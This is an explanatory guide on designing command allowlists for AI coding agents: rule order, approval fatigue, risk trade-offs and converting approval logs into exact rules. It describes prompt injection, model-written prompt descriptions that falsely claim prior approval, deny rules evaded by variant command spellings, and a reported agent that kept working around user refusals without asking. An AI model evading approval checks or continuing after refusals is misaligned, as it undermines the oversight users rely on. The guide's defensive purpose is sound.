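# Command allowlists for AI agents: starting from exact matches and widening them with logged approvals

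## How AI agents ask before running a command

A command allowlist, also called a whitelist, is a set of rules naming the shell commands that an AI agent may run without asking anyone. The shell is the program that takes typed commands and passes them to the operating system. Shell commands can do nearly anything the user's account can do, such as run a test suite, delete a directory or send a file to another machine. Coding agents use the shell constantly because developers build and test software there. Most of these agents stop before some commands and ask a person for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 asked for approval in this way and 14 had rules that users write in advance. An allowlist reduces the number of questions, but it is difficult to do this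 without also letting through commands that someone should have checked.

### From proposal to shell

A language model can only produce text, including requests to use a tool, such as a request to run `npm test` in the shell. (npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines as its tests.) A separate program, the harness, checks each request against its rules, then runs the command, refuses it or asks the user for approval. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro are coding agents that each include a harness. The model takes no part in the check, so a user who writes "don't push" in the agent's instructions changes what the model tries to do but needs a rule to change what the harness will run.

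Claude Code checks a command in six steps, which Anthropic describes for developers building on it. First, it runs hooks, which are the user's own scripts and can refuse a command outright. Second, it looks for a matching deny rule, and third, for a matching ask rule. Fourth, it applies the session's permission mode, a general setting for how much may run without asking. Fifth, it checks the allow rules and also passes commands it recognises as read-only, such as `ls` or `grep`, which need no rule. Sixth, it asks a person about any command that is still undecided.

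Suppose the agent proposes `npm test` in a new project with no rules, and the session is in Manual mode, where a person approves commands. The command is not on the read-only list, so no step decides it and an approval prompt appears. The prompt shows the command with a short description ("Run the test suite") and offers four answers. "Yes" runs the command once in the shell, and the harness returns the output to the model. "No" refuses it, and the user can attach a reason for the model to read. A third answer switches the session to automatic review. The remaining answer, "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", runs the command and saves an allow rule that applies in later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

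That saved rule is wider than the command the user just read. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers `npm test` alone or followed by any arguments. From then on, a matching command passes at the allow step without a prompt.

Under newer defaults, agents ask a person about fewer commands. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, where a reviewer model (a second AI model) approves or blocks the commands that would otherwise have prompted the person. The rules still apply first, but Anthropic suspends the broadest ones in auto mode and keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`. Codex relies on a sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system sets on the files and networks a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands in the working directory without asking and needs approval for network access or for edits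 elsewhere. An ordinary `npm test` would run without a prompt in Codex, and the rules matter for commands that need to run outside the sandbox.

### Rules and their order

An allow rule lets a matching command run without approval, an ask rule always requires a person's approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. More than one rule can match the same command, so every harness needs an order of precedence. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If one rule denies every command of `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, and another allows only the harmless command `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`.

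Codex has the same three outcomes under other names (`allow`, `prompt`, `forbidden`). OpenAI's *Rules* describes the order differently, stating that the most restrictive decision applies when several rules match, but the result for a single command is the same. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, also uses this order and adds a few hardcoded refusals that users cannot override.

A line may also hold several commands joined by shell operators, as in `git status && npm test`. Claude Code checks each command and runs the line without a prompt only if every command is allowed to run without one. Codex does the same for simple chains. When a line uses more elaborate shell features, Codex applies the rules to the whole line as a single command.

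Because of this order, even a carelessly written allow rule can never loosen an existing deny or ask rule. This protection works only if the existing rule matches the command.

Rules differ, too, in how much text they cover, and there are four common forms:

- An exact-match rule matches one command string and nothing else. In Claude Code any rule without an asterisk works this way, so `npm test` written alone matches only `npm test`.
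- A prefix rule fixes the first words and accepts anything after them. The Codex pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, and the same command with further options. Codex compares the pattern with the argument list, that is, the command already split into program name and separate arguments.
- A glob is a pattern in which `*` stands for any text, like the `npm test *` that Claude Code offers to save.
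- A regular expression, or regex, belongs to a richer pattern language that can restrict which characters may appear in each place. Zed gives the example `^cargo\s+(build|test|check)`, which matches commands that begin with `cargo`, the build tool of the Rust language, and one of three subcommands.

Not every product has all four. Junie, the coding agent from JetBrains, takes exact commands or regular expressions for its terminal rules.

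### Why an allowlist fails differently from a denylist

An agent with an allowlist runs the listed commands without asking and asks before running any others. A denylist instead blocks the listed commands and lets the agent run everything else. In Zed, the difference can depend on one setting, the default for terminal commands that match no pattern. If the default is "confirm", the allow patterns work as an allowlist, and if it is "allow", the deny patterns work as a denylist.

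Both lists will be incomplete because their rules match the text of a command, and one program can be called in many forms: by its full path, from inside a second shell, or with an option before the subcommand. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a sample configuration that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, with a note that the rule does not match if an option comes between `git` and `push`. Anthropic writes that a deny rule covers the form the model usually produces but "isn't a security boundary around the program".

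An unmatched form of a command runs under a denylist but raises a prompt under an allowlist, which is annoying but does no damage. In the forum thread *Terminal allow list doesn't work?*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reported still getting prompts after allowing the build script `gradlew` in two spellings. The explanation offered there was that the agent called the script in different ways, so each variant needed its own entry.

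Claude Code matches allow rules more cautiously than deny and ask rules. A shell command can begin by setting environment variables, which are named values that can change how a program behaves. Deny and ask rules ignore all such settings when matching a command, but allow rules ignore only those for a fixed set of variables that Anthropic considers safe. When Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it asks the user for approval instead of treating the command as read-only.

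None of this protects against an allow rule that covers too much, which lets unintended commands run just as a gap in a denylist does. A missing allowlist entry normally leads to a prompt, but some runs have no one to answer it. Claude Code has a mode for automated pipelines that refuses any command it would otherwise ask about.

### Approval fatigue

Asking the user as a fallback is safe only while somebody reads the prompts, and they add up quickly. Wang and colleagues note that one refactoring task can trigger dozens. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe a smaller case in which Kiro, asked to fix a failing test, would stop for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. Each prompt is reasonable on its own, but two of the three concern the same test suite.

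They also report that during one week of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version, Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. Users therefore refused fewer than five requests per thousand tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts and describes the resulting problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

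An approval rate alone cannot show fatigue, because an attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. Two other findings from Anthropic are better evidence. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they can say no when the question seems worth reading. Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command (nothing dangerous could actually run). Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

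The testers worked in a test environment, and a developer guarding a real repository may well check commands more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline comes from comparing different people early and late in their sessions. Anthropic also published the result in a post promoting the automatic reviewer that replaces the prompts, as Amazon did with the Kiro figures. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously bad.

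Evidence from outside the vendors supports this, though it is self-reported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific and not meant to represent developers in general. Asked about seven types of action, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. The shares for single types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, against 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. People who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close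 review than people who knew of none (70% against 43%).

Users tired of prompts also change their settings. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, estimate from use inside OpenAI that 720 of every 10,000 Codex actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. They describe people responding by switching to full access or writing prefix rules that are far too permissive. A sizable minority had allowed every command starting with `python`, which is close to allowing everything because Python will run any program it is given. In Kiro's sample week, 13.4% of sessions started with all tools trusted, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, connect this to older research on permission systems, in which users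 overwhelmed by prompts often granted more than they should have.

### Over-allows and needless prompts

An allowlist can go wrong in two ways. An over-allow is a command that runs without an approval prompt even though the policy's author would not have permitted it. A needless prompt is an approval prompt for a command the author would have permitted. The policy's author is whoever is responsible for the list, such as a developer on a personal machine or a security team that writes rules for a whole company.

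Both definitions depend on the policy author's judgement, not on what somebody clicked. Kiro's 97.1% therefore does not measure needless prompts, because some of those approvals may have been for commands that a careful policy would have stopped. An approval log, which records the commands an agent proposed and who or what decided each one, has the same limitation. A log full of approvals is good evidence of what the agent does every day, but weaker evidence of what it should be allowed to do. Only 20% of the respondents to Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agent actions.

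Reducing needless prompts tends to increase over-allows, and vice versa. Replacing `npm test` with `npm test *` means the agent no longer asks each time it adds an argument, but the new rule also approves arguments nobody has looked at. A needless prompt takes a few seconds and a little attention, while a single over-allow can delete work or leak a password. But the user notices every needless prompt, and an over-allow raises no prompt, so someone who adjusts the list based only on annoyance will keep widening it.

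## Why to start with exact matches

People tend to widen an allowlist when it annoys them, so it matters how narrow the list is at the start. Two published guides recommend starting with exact matches. Salesforce, whose coding agent Agentforce Vibes reads a file of safe commands, tells users to add flexible patterns only for families of commands they have come to trust. Hexi's *Write Safe Policies*, a guide to a tool that runs commands locally under a written policy, gives a starting list of three exact entries: `git status`, `git diff` and a test run on one named file. Neither guide offers data for this advice, which rests on an argument about risk. A little notation helps show where that argument holds.

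### The risk that a rule adds

Let L(r) be the set of commands that a rule r admits, meaning the commands that run without a prompt because of it. For the exact-match rule `npm test`, L(r) contains one string, and for `npm test *` it contains endlessly many. Before writing the rule, a person has normally read one or a few of these commands. The added risk comes from the others:

added risk of r = Σ p(c) × h(c), over every command c in L(r) that nobody has reviewed

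Here p(c) is the number of times the agent will propose the command c in a period such as a month, and h(c) is the average harm when c runs without a prompt. If someone writes an exact-match rule from a command they have just reviewed, the set contains no unreviewed commands, so the sum is zero. The formula leaves out the risk that the same text does something different later, but that risk applies to both exact and wide rules.

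In practice, an exact rule may admit slightly more than one string. Anthropic explains that Claude Code removes certain wrappers before it compares a command with the rules. One of them is `timeout`, which only sets a time limit, so a rule for `npm test` also admits `timeout 30 npm test`. This hardly changes the argument for starting with exact matches.

For a wide rule, the sum has a huge number of terms, but nearly all of them are close to zero because the agent will never propose most of the strings that a glob admits. The risk comes from the few commands that are both plausible and harmful. Salesforce's example of a flexible pattern is `git checkout ...`, and the three commands it lists as approved switch to a branch, create a branch and open a tagged version. But `git checkout` can also overwrite a file and discard uncommitted edits, which someone who approved the pattern with branches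 in mind may never have considered. Salesforce does warn that the pattern means trusting all possible arguments.

The values of p(c) describe an agent doing ordinary work. An attacker can make a rare command certain by planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The relevant measure against an attacker is therefore the harm of the worst command in L(r), however unlikely that command is in ordinary work.

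There is some theoretical support for the idea that a command close to an approved one is probably fine too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that faces errors it can't repair and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and the paper assumes that this works less reliably as the situations grow less alike. Under this and other standard assumptions, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor while gradually needing less help. An allowlist that starts with exact matches and widens slowly works in much the same way.

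The plan needs a good measure of similarity, though, and spelling is a poor one. Claude Code runs `find` without asking when it only searches for files, but adding `-delete` makes the command delete the files it finds. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running that version, even if the user has written a prefix rule for `find`. A harness that compared spelling without this special case would treat the two commands as similar.

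### Which mistakes the user notices

If a rule starts too wide, the agent can run commands it shouldn't without prompting the user, so nobody may ever correct the rule. If it starts too narrow, the user will see a needless prompt the next time the agent tries a variant of the command, and can widen the rule then. For the same reason, designers of secure systems have long preferred mechanisms that fail by refusing permission.

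The user may still discover a harmful command after it has run. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 73.9% said they manually reviewed the agent's changes and 67.0% said they checked its logs or reasoning. Such a review will probably catch a deleted source file, and version control may restore the file, but it can't undo the leak of a password.

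A wide rule also removes the information that would show it is wrong. Statisticians call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes someone in a packing plant who looks at apples one at a time and decides from each one's appearance whether to taste it. They find out whether an apple is good only if they taste it. In the formal setting of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner's history has a star in place of the true label for each apple not tasted.

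When a person answers an approval prompt, the log records their decision, but when a rule approves a command, the log records only that the rule matched. The exact rule `npm test` stops prompts for one string the user has already judged, whereas `npm test *` stops them for every variant, including any the user would have refused. Another benefit of starting with exact rules is that new variants still prompt the user, so the log keeps collecting the decisions needed to choose later whether to widen a rule.

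The apple analogy overstates how reliable approval prompts are, because a click records only what somebody chose, whereas a taste reveals what the apple is really like. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often people approve actions that should be refused. Each of 80 volunteers judged twelve actions proposed by an agent, six of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Those who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 forbidden actions, or 55%. Adding the exact arguments reduced this to 43%, and adding the original restriction and a full history reduced it to about 33%.

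The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and many of the violations depended on earlier steps, so the 55% doesn't apply directly to shell commands. But it does make the zero in the formula less certain, because if the user saves a careless approval as an exact rule, the mistake repeats every time the agent proposes that command. Hexi's guide sensibly suggests allowing only commands you would be willing to run yourself.

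### The same text with a different effect

An exact rule fixes the text of a command but not its effect, which can change with the state of the machine. In the notation above, h(c) should be h(c, s), the harm from command c when the machine is in state s. Once a reviewer has approved the command in one state, the rule allows it in every later state.

The state that `npm test` depends on changes constantly. A coding agent edits the project's test files as part of its job, so an hour after the approval the same command may run code that nobody has read. The command also depends on the working directory, so in a repository with ten packages, one saved rule for `npm test` can cover ten different scripts. Environment variables set before the session can affect what the command does without appearing in its text, and an upgrade can replace the npm program itself.

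It is hard to say when a rule becomes too broad. The broad rules that Anthropic suspends in auto mode include those for package managers' run commands. A rule for `npm test` stays in force, even though that command also runs a script from the project. Anthropic describes its list of suspended rules as a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested how much an approver misses by reading only text. They give the example of `make clean && make`, which in one workspace deletes old build output and recompiles the program, as expected, but in another deletes the source code and the repository's history. The only difference is the Makefile, the project file that defines what `make` does.

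The experiment used 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user makes an innocent request that involves running a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Because the commands are identical, an exact-match rule allows both tasks or neither.

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The figure was 69.6% under CARE, a checker that applies fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a model, and 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode. A reviewer model that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the tasks' safe twins, so it mostly blocked indiscriminately. The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a container without network access, shows a reviewer model what changed, then keeps the result or rolls it back. It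 reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

Wu, Chen and colleagues deliberately hid the harm inside the tool in every dangerous task, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary projects contain such a tool. The researchers also didn't test a user-written allowlist. The twins still show a limit that more careful patterns can't remove.

A sequence of commands can create the same problem. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later proposes to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless. If the user had saved an exact rule for that command in a month when the file held only totals, the agent would send the raw rows without asking for approval.

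Anyone writing exact rules should therefore consider how much a command's effect can vary. `git status` does much the same thing each time in a repository the user trusts. Allowing `npm test` is closer to trusting whatever code the agent writes into the project. If that is too much trust, a sandbox will help more than a tighter pattern.

### The objection from fatigue

An exact rule prevents an approval prompt only when the agent repeats the same command, and agents constantly vary file names and options. A list of exact rules therefore leaves many prompts, which tend to look alike. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

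Other users keep the prompts but write rules that remove most of their value. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a shell allow rule by hand. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether these last two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules, but either way, many people who started with prompts ended up with almost no check.

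If narrow rules send a reviewer more requests than they can check reliably, those rules could make a system less safe than moderately wide ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity, and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. A guard program scores 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and decides which ones to send to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions, the best setting.

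Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the fatigue assumed in the paper. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused a dangerous command less often as the session went on, which supports the direction of the assumed effect but not its exact curve.

Whether widening a family of commands makes things better or worse depends on two effects. Let q be the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer stops at the current number of prompts, and q′ the larger share they would stop with fewer prompts. Let H(F) be the expected harm from the family if nobody checked it, and H(rest) the same for all the other commands that raise prompts. Widening loses q × H(F), because the reviewer no longer sees the family. It gains (q′ − q) × H(rest), because the reviewer is fresher for everything else. So it reduces total harm when

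q × H(F) < (q′ − q) × H(rest)

On an invented day with 100 prompts, 85 come from two command families that only display information about particular files. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops a randomly placed dangerous command about 56% of the time. Widening the allowlist to cover both families leaves 15 prompts, and the reviewer then stops every dangerous command among them. This lets less harm through overall as long as the two families would cause less than about four fifths of the harm that the other 15 prompts would. Commands that only display information should be well below that limit, but the harm from allowing every `python` command would be far above it.

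Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but the inequality shows that the objection can be answered while still starting from exact matches, by widening the allowlist early to cover frequent, harmless families of commands, while people still read the prompts. The approval log can show which families are frequent, but someone has to read up on what their commands can do because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

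### An experiment with user-written rules

One experiment has compared rules written in advance with the alternatives. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people outside the software industry in August 2026 and analysed the results of 113. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

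One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model approved eight of the required actions and referred the other ten actions, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first set four standing rules to "allow", "ask" or "never", one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

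| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the third group after random assignment ended, but the pattern was similar without them.

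In the group with standing rules, only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 at a prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions at prompts during the day, and they usually said yes. If they had refused those prompts as often as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than either other group.

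Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. All 31 participants who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many people would want an assistant to do that. In this study, overreach means an action that nobody had asked for, which the policy's author might still allow.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence for exact-match rules. Its participants weren't developers, didn't use a shell and had nothing real at stake. Their rules covered whole categories of consequence, which makes them wider than most prefix rules. They also wrote the rules before seeing any actions, whereas an exact rule starts from a command the user has already seen. The experiment therefore can't show whether exact rules would have blocked more.

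The two groups with fewer prompts approved a larger share of the overreach they saw, which counts against the reply to the fatigue objection. Cutting prompts didn't by itself make people more careful. A session of about eleven minutes may be too short for anyone to tire, and Yan can't explain why the third group approved so much, since its members saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask". But anyone who widens a rule to improve attention elsewhere should check whether attention does improve.

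People may also have avoided firm answers because the categories were wide. Three of the four contained both required actions and overreach, so "allow" would have let unwanted actions through and "never" would have blocked useful ones. Width isn't the whole explanation, because every private-data action was overreach and 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category. Yan suggests letting a system propose narrower rules from repeated decisions. For example, after a user approves several messages to one recipient, the system could offer to allow messages to that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Such a rule would be close to an exact match, but the experiment didn't include it.

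## Recording commands and turning them into exact rules

Exact rules are based on commands someone has already seen, so writing them requires a record of what the agent proposed and what happened to each proposal. Claude Code and Codex can both export such a record, but not with their default settings. Codex exports no logs until the user turns export on, and Claude Code omits the text of shell commands from its exported events unless the user sets an option to include it. Even with every logging option on, both logs have gaps that matter for writing rules.

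### What to log

A useful log has ten fields for each proposed command:

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Raw string | An exact rule has to reproduce this text |
| Argument list | Codex matches its rules against this, and it shows where each argument ends |
| Working directory | `npm test` can run a different script in each directory |
| Project | A habit in one repository may not suit another |
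| Session | Ten uses in one afternoon are weaker evidence of a habit than ten uses in ten sessions |
| Decision | Allowed, refused, or dismissed without an answer |
| Decider | A person, a rule, the permission mode, a hook or a reviewer model |
| Matching rule | Shows what each existing rule lets through |
| Sandbox state | A command may have been harmless only because the sandbox confined it |
| Result | Whether the command started, and whether it succeeded |

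It is best to write the entry before the command starts and add the result afterwards, so that a command that crashes the machine still leaves an entry. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends logging side effects before they happen, a rule that comes from its 30 design decisions for harnesses, drawn largely from building one called Crewroom.

Claude Code spreads these fields over two events. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes a decision event, which records the outcome and its source, and a result event, which follows when the command finishes. They share an identifier, so they are easy to join. A refused command produces no result event, so a list built only from results leaves out refusals. The command text can also differ between the two events, because a hook may rewrite a command while approving it.

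The decision event has six possible sources. Four mean that a person approved once, approved permanently, refused, or dismissed the prompt without answering. The fifth is a hook. The sixth, `config`, covers nearly everything else, including saved rules, company policy, the permission mode and tools that Claude Code treats as inherently safe. The event doesn't show which of these applied, so the log doesn't identify the matching rule. The reviewer model has no separate source, so its approvals presumably appear as `config` too.

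The labels are less reliable in automated runs. The source `user_permanent` normally marks a person choosing "don't ask again", but in these runs it also marks every later command that matches the saved rule, so a hundred such entries could come from one click.

A hook can supply some of the missing details. belljun3395's *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec* lists the working directory and the permission mode among the data hooks receive. A small script could save both for each command, along with the identifier that links them to the exported events.

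Codex's events are simpler. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a decision event, which shows whether an approval or denial came from the configuration or the user, and a result event, which gives the duration, success and part of the output. Each event includes the sandbox and approval settings. In March 2026, a code change by gabec-openai (2026), *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*, gave the automated reviewer its own source, so its approvals are no longer mixed with those from users or rules. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the export can also include network connections that Codex's proxy allowed or blocked. These help show what a command tried to do.

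Full command text sometimes contains passwords or access tokens, so the log needs at least as much protection as the project itself.

### What an approval shows

A log can show that a command ran and that a person approved it, but neither fact makes the command safe. Many commands also run without anyone's approval.

Sessions with prompts switched off supply a lot of usage but no approvals. Axiomantic's *permissions-from-transcripts*, an add-on that proposes allow rules from such sessions, counts only commands that finished without an error. It never proposes a command that changes files or other state, and it leaves a person to copy any rules into the settings. The last two precautions matter most, because a command can finish without an error and still do harm, such as deleting the wrong directory. The sessions do show how often each command is used, which is p(c) in the formula for added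 risk.

Scheduled jobs raise a similar problem, since nobody may be there to approve anything. Joshi recommends marking each turn of work in the log as watched only if a message from the person started it. A rule-writer can then leave out approvals from unwatched turns.

Even a real click doesn't reliably show consent. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, and respondents could choose several answers. About half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some looked at only one part, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

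These answers are self-reported, and the sample came from professional contacts and online communities, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the log entry is the same whether someone read the command carefully or approved it by reflex.

The survey also gives some idea of which approvals to trust more. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Familiarity made respondents less careful, so somebody's first approval of `npm test` probably took more thought than their hundredth. This fits Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

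Careful reviewers can also be misled, because prompts often omit information the reviewer needs. Wang and colleagues note that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a preview of file changes or a plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

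Approvals also depend on the task and the environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 82.2% were more likely to grant one in an isolated environment. A person may approve a `git push` because they have just asked for it and the container holds nothing valuable, but an allow rule records only the text of the command.

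The log should record refusals as well as approvals. If a person approved a string nine times and refused it once, the command may be dangerous in some circumstances, and someone should find out before turning the string into a rule. Some apparent refusals are accidents, though. Joshi describes a harness that shuts down with a prompt still open, cancels the request, and later treats the cancellation as a refusal.

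The commands that follow a refusal also need review. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. If it didn't, a log reader that counts only successful commands would collect the workaround.

Finally, text in the log may come indirectly from an attacker. A web page with planted instructions can lead an agent to propose a command many times, and a tired user may approve it each time. The model also writes the description shown in the approval prompt, and Joshi warns of descriptions that claim prior approval. A rule-writer should therefore take the decision from the field that the harness fills in, not from the description. Invisible characters can disguise a command on screen, so anyone reviewing the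 log should see them as codes. Anyone who asks a language model to summarise the log is also giving it untrusted text.

### From a logged line to a rule

The conversion should find the exact rules that would have spared the user a prompt. It should parse commands the same way the harness does, because otherwise a rule that looks right may never match. If the converter can't determine how the harness would parse a line, it should leave that line off the allowlist so that the command still prompts the user.

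The converter should split a line that joins several commands wherever the harness does. Claude Code splits at shell operators such as `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`, and at line breaks. Anthropic explains that when a user permanently approves such a line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five rules. For `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` is read-only and doesn't need approval.

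Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. OpenAI explains that if the script contains even one redirection or variable, Codex treats the whole script as one command given to the shell. A rule for `npm test` then doesn't match, even if those two words appear in the script. The narrow fix is a rule containing the complete script, since a rule that names only the shell would allow every script of this kind.

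Splitting a joined command line into separate rules can discard a condition that the reviewer relied on. In `npm test && git push origin login-fix`, the push happens only if the tests pass. A reviewer might approve that line but not want a rule that allows the push alone. `cd packages/api && npm test` runs the tests of one package, but a separate rule for `npm test` applies in every directory. When a person refuses a joined line, the log doesn't show which part they objected to, so the refusal should count against the whole line and prompt a closer look at each part.

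**Wrappers.** The converter can remove the wrappers that Claude Code ignores, which include `timeout`, `time`, `nice` and `nohup`, but it shouldn't remove anything else. Tools such as `npx` and `docker exec` also run the command that follows them, but Claude Code keeps them in the text it matches against rules. For these, Anthropic recommends a rule that includes both the runner and the inner command. Codex requires a pattern to match from the first word, so a Codex rule for `npm test` doesn't cover `npm test` run through `timeout`.

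The converter can drop an environment variable assignment before a command only if Claude Code treats the variable as safe, as it does with `NODE_ENV=test`. It should keep commands with other assignments separate from the bare command. Merging them would overstate how many prompts a rule for the bare command avoids and hide assignments that may change what the program does.

A redirection sends a command's output to a file or takes its input from one. Claude Code checks the command against the command rules and the file against the file rules. The converter can therefore count `npm test > out.txt` as `npm test`, but Claude Code may still prompt if it isn't allowed to write to `out.txt`. Redirections that don't involve a file, such as `2>&1`, which merges error messages into the ordinary output, don't need the file check. Joshi notes that harnesses that prompt for every redirection are noisy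 and train people to click yes.

The table shows how the two harnesses read five logged lines.

| Logged line | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| `git status && npm test` | Checks each command | Checks each command |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Matches a rule for `npm test` | Needs a rule that starts with `timeout` |
| `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | Matches a rule for `npm test` | Treats the script as one unit |
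| `npm test > out.txt` | Matches a rule for `npm test`, then checks the file | Treats the script as one unit |
| `npm test src/*.js` | Can't match this text exactly | Treats the script as one unit |

The last line can't be copied into an exact rule because Claude Code reads every `*` in a command rule as a wildcard. The copied rule would also accept any other text between `src/` and `.js`, including spaces and further options. The converter should set such lines aside. The user can approve these commands each time or write a hook that compares the complete text.

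OpenAI documents only prefix rules for Codex, so the closest equivalent of an exact rule is a prefix that contains the whole command.

Next, the converter should drop commands that wouldn't have triggered an approval prompt. These include Claude Code's read-only commands, most commands that stay inside the Codex sandbox, and anything an existing rule allows. Using the recorded decisions to identify them is safer than using a list of program names, because whether a command triggers a prompt can depend on context. For example, Claude Code prompts in Manual mode when a line changes to another directory and then runs `git`, even if both parts are read-only, because `git` can run programs that the new directory specifies.

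A rule for a command that never recurs saves no prompts, but someone still has to review and maintain it. Three approvals by a person, spread over at least two sessions, seem a reasonable minimum before a rule is considered, though the choice of three over four is arbitrary. Requiring separate sessions matters more than the exact count, because it filters out commands that an agent repeated while stuck on one problem. A command that meets the minimum goes to a reviewer, who decides whether the agent may run it without asking.

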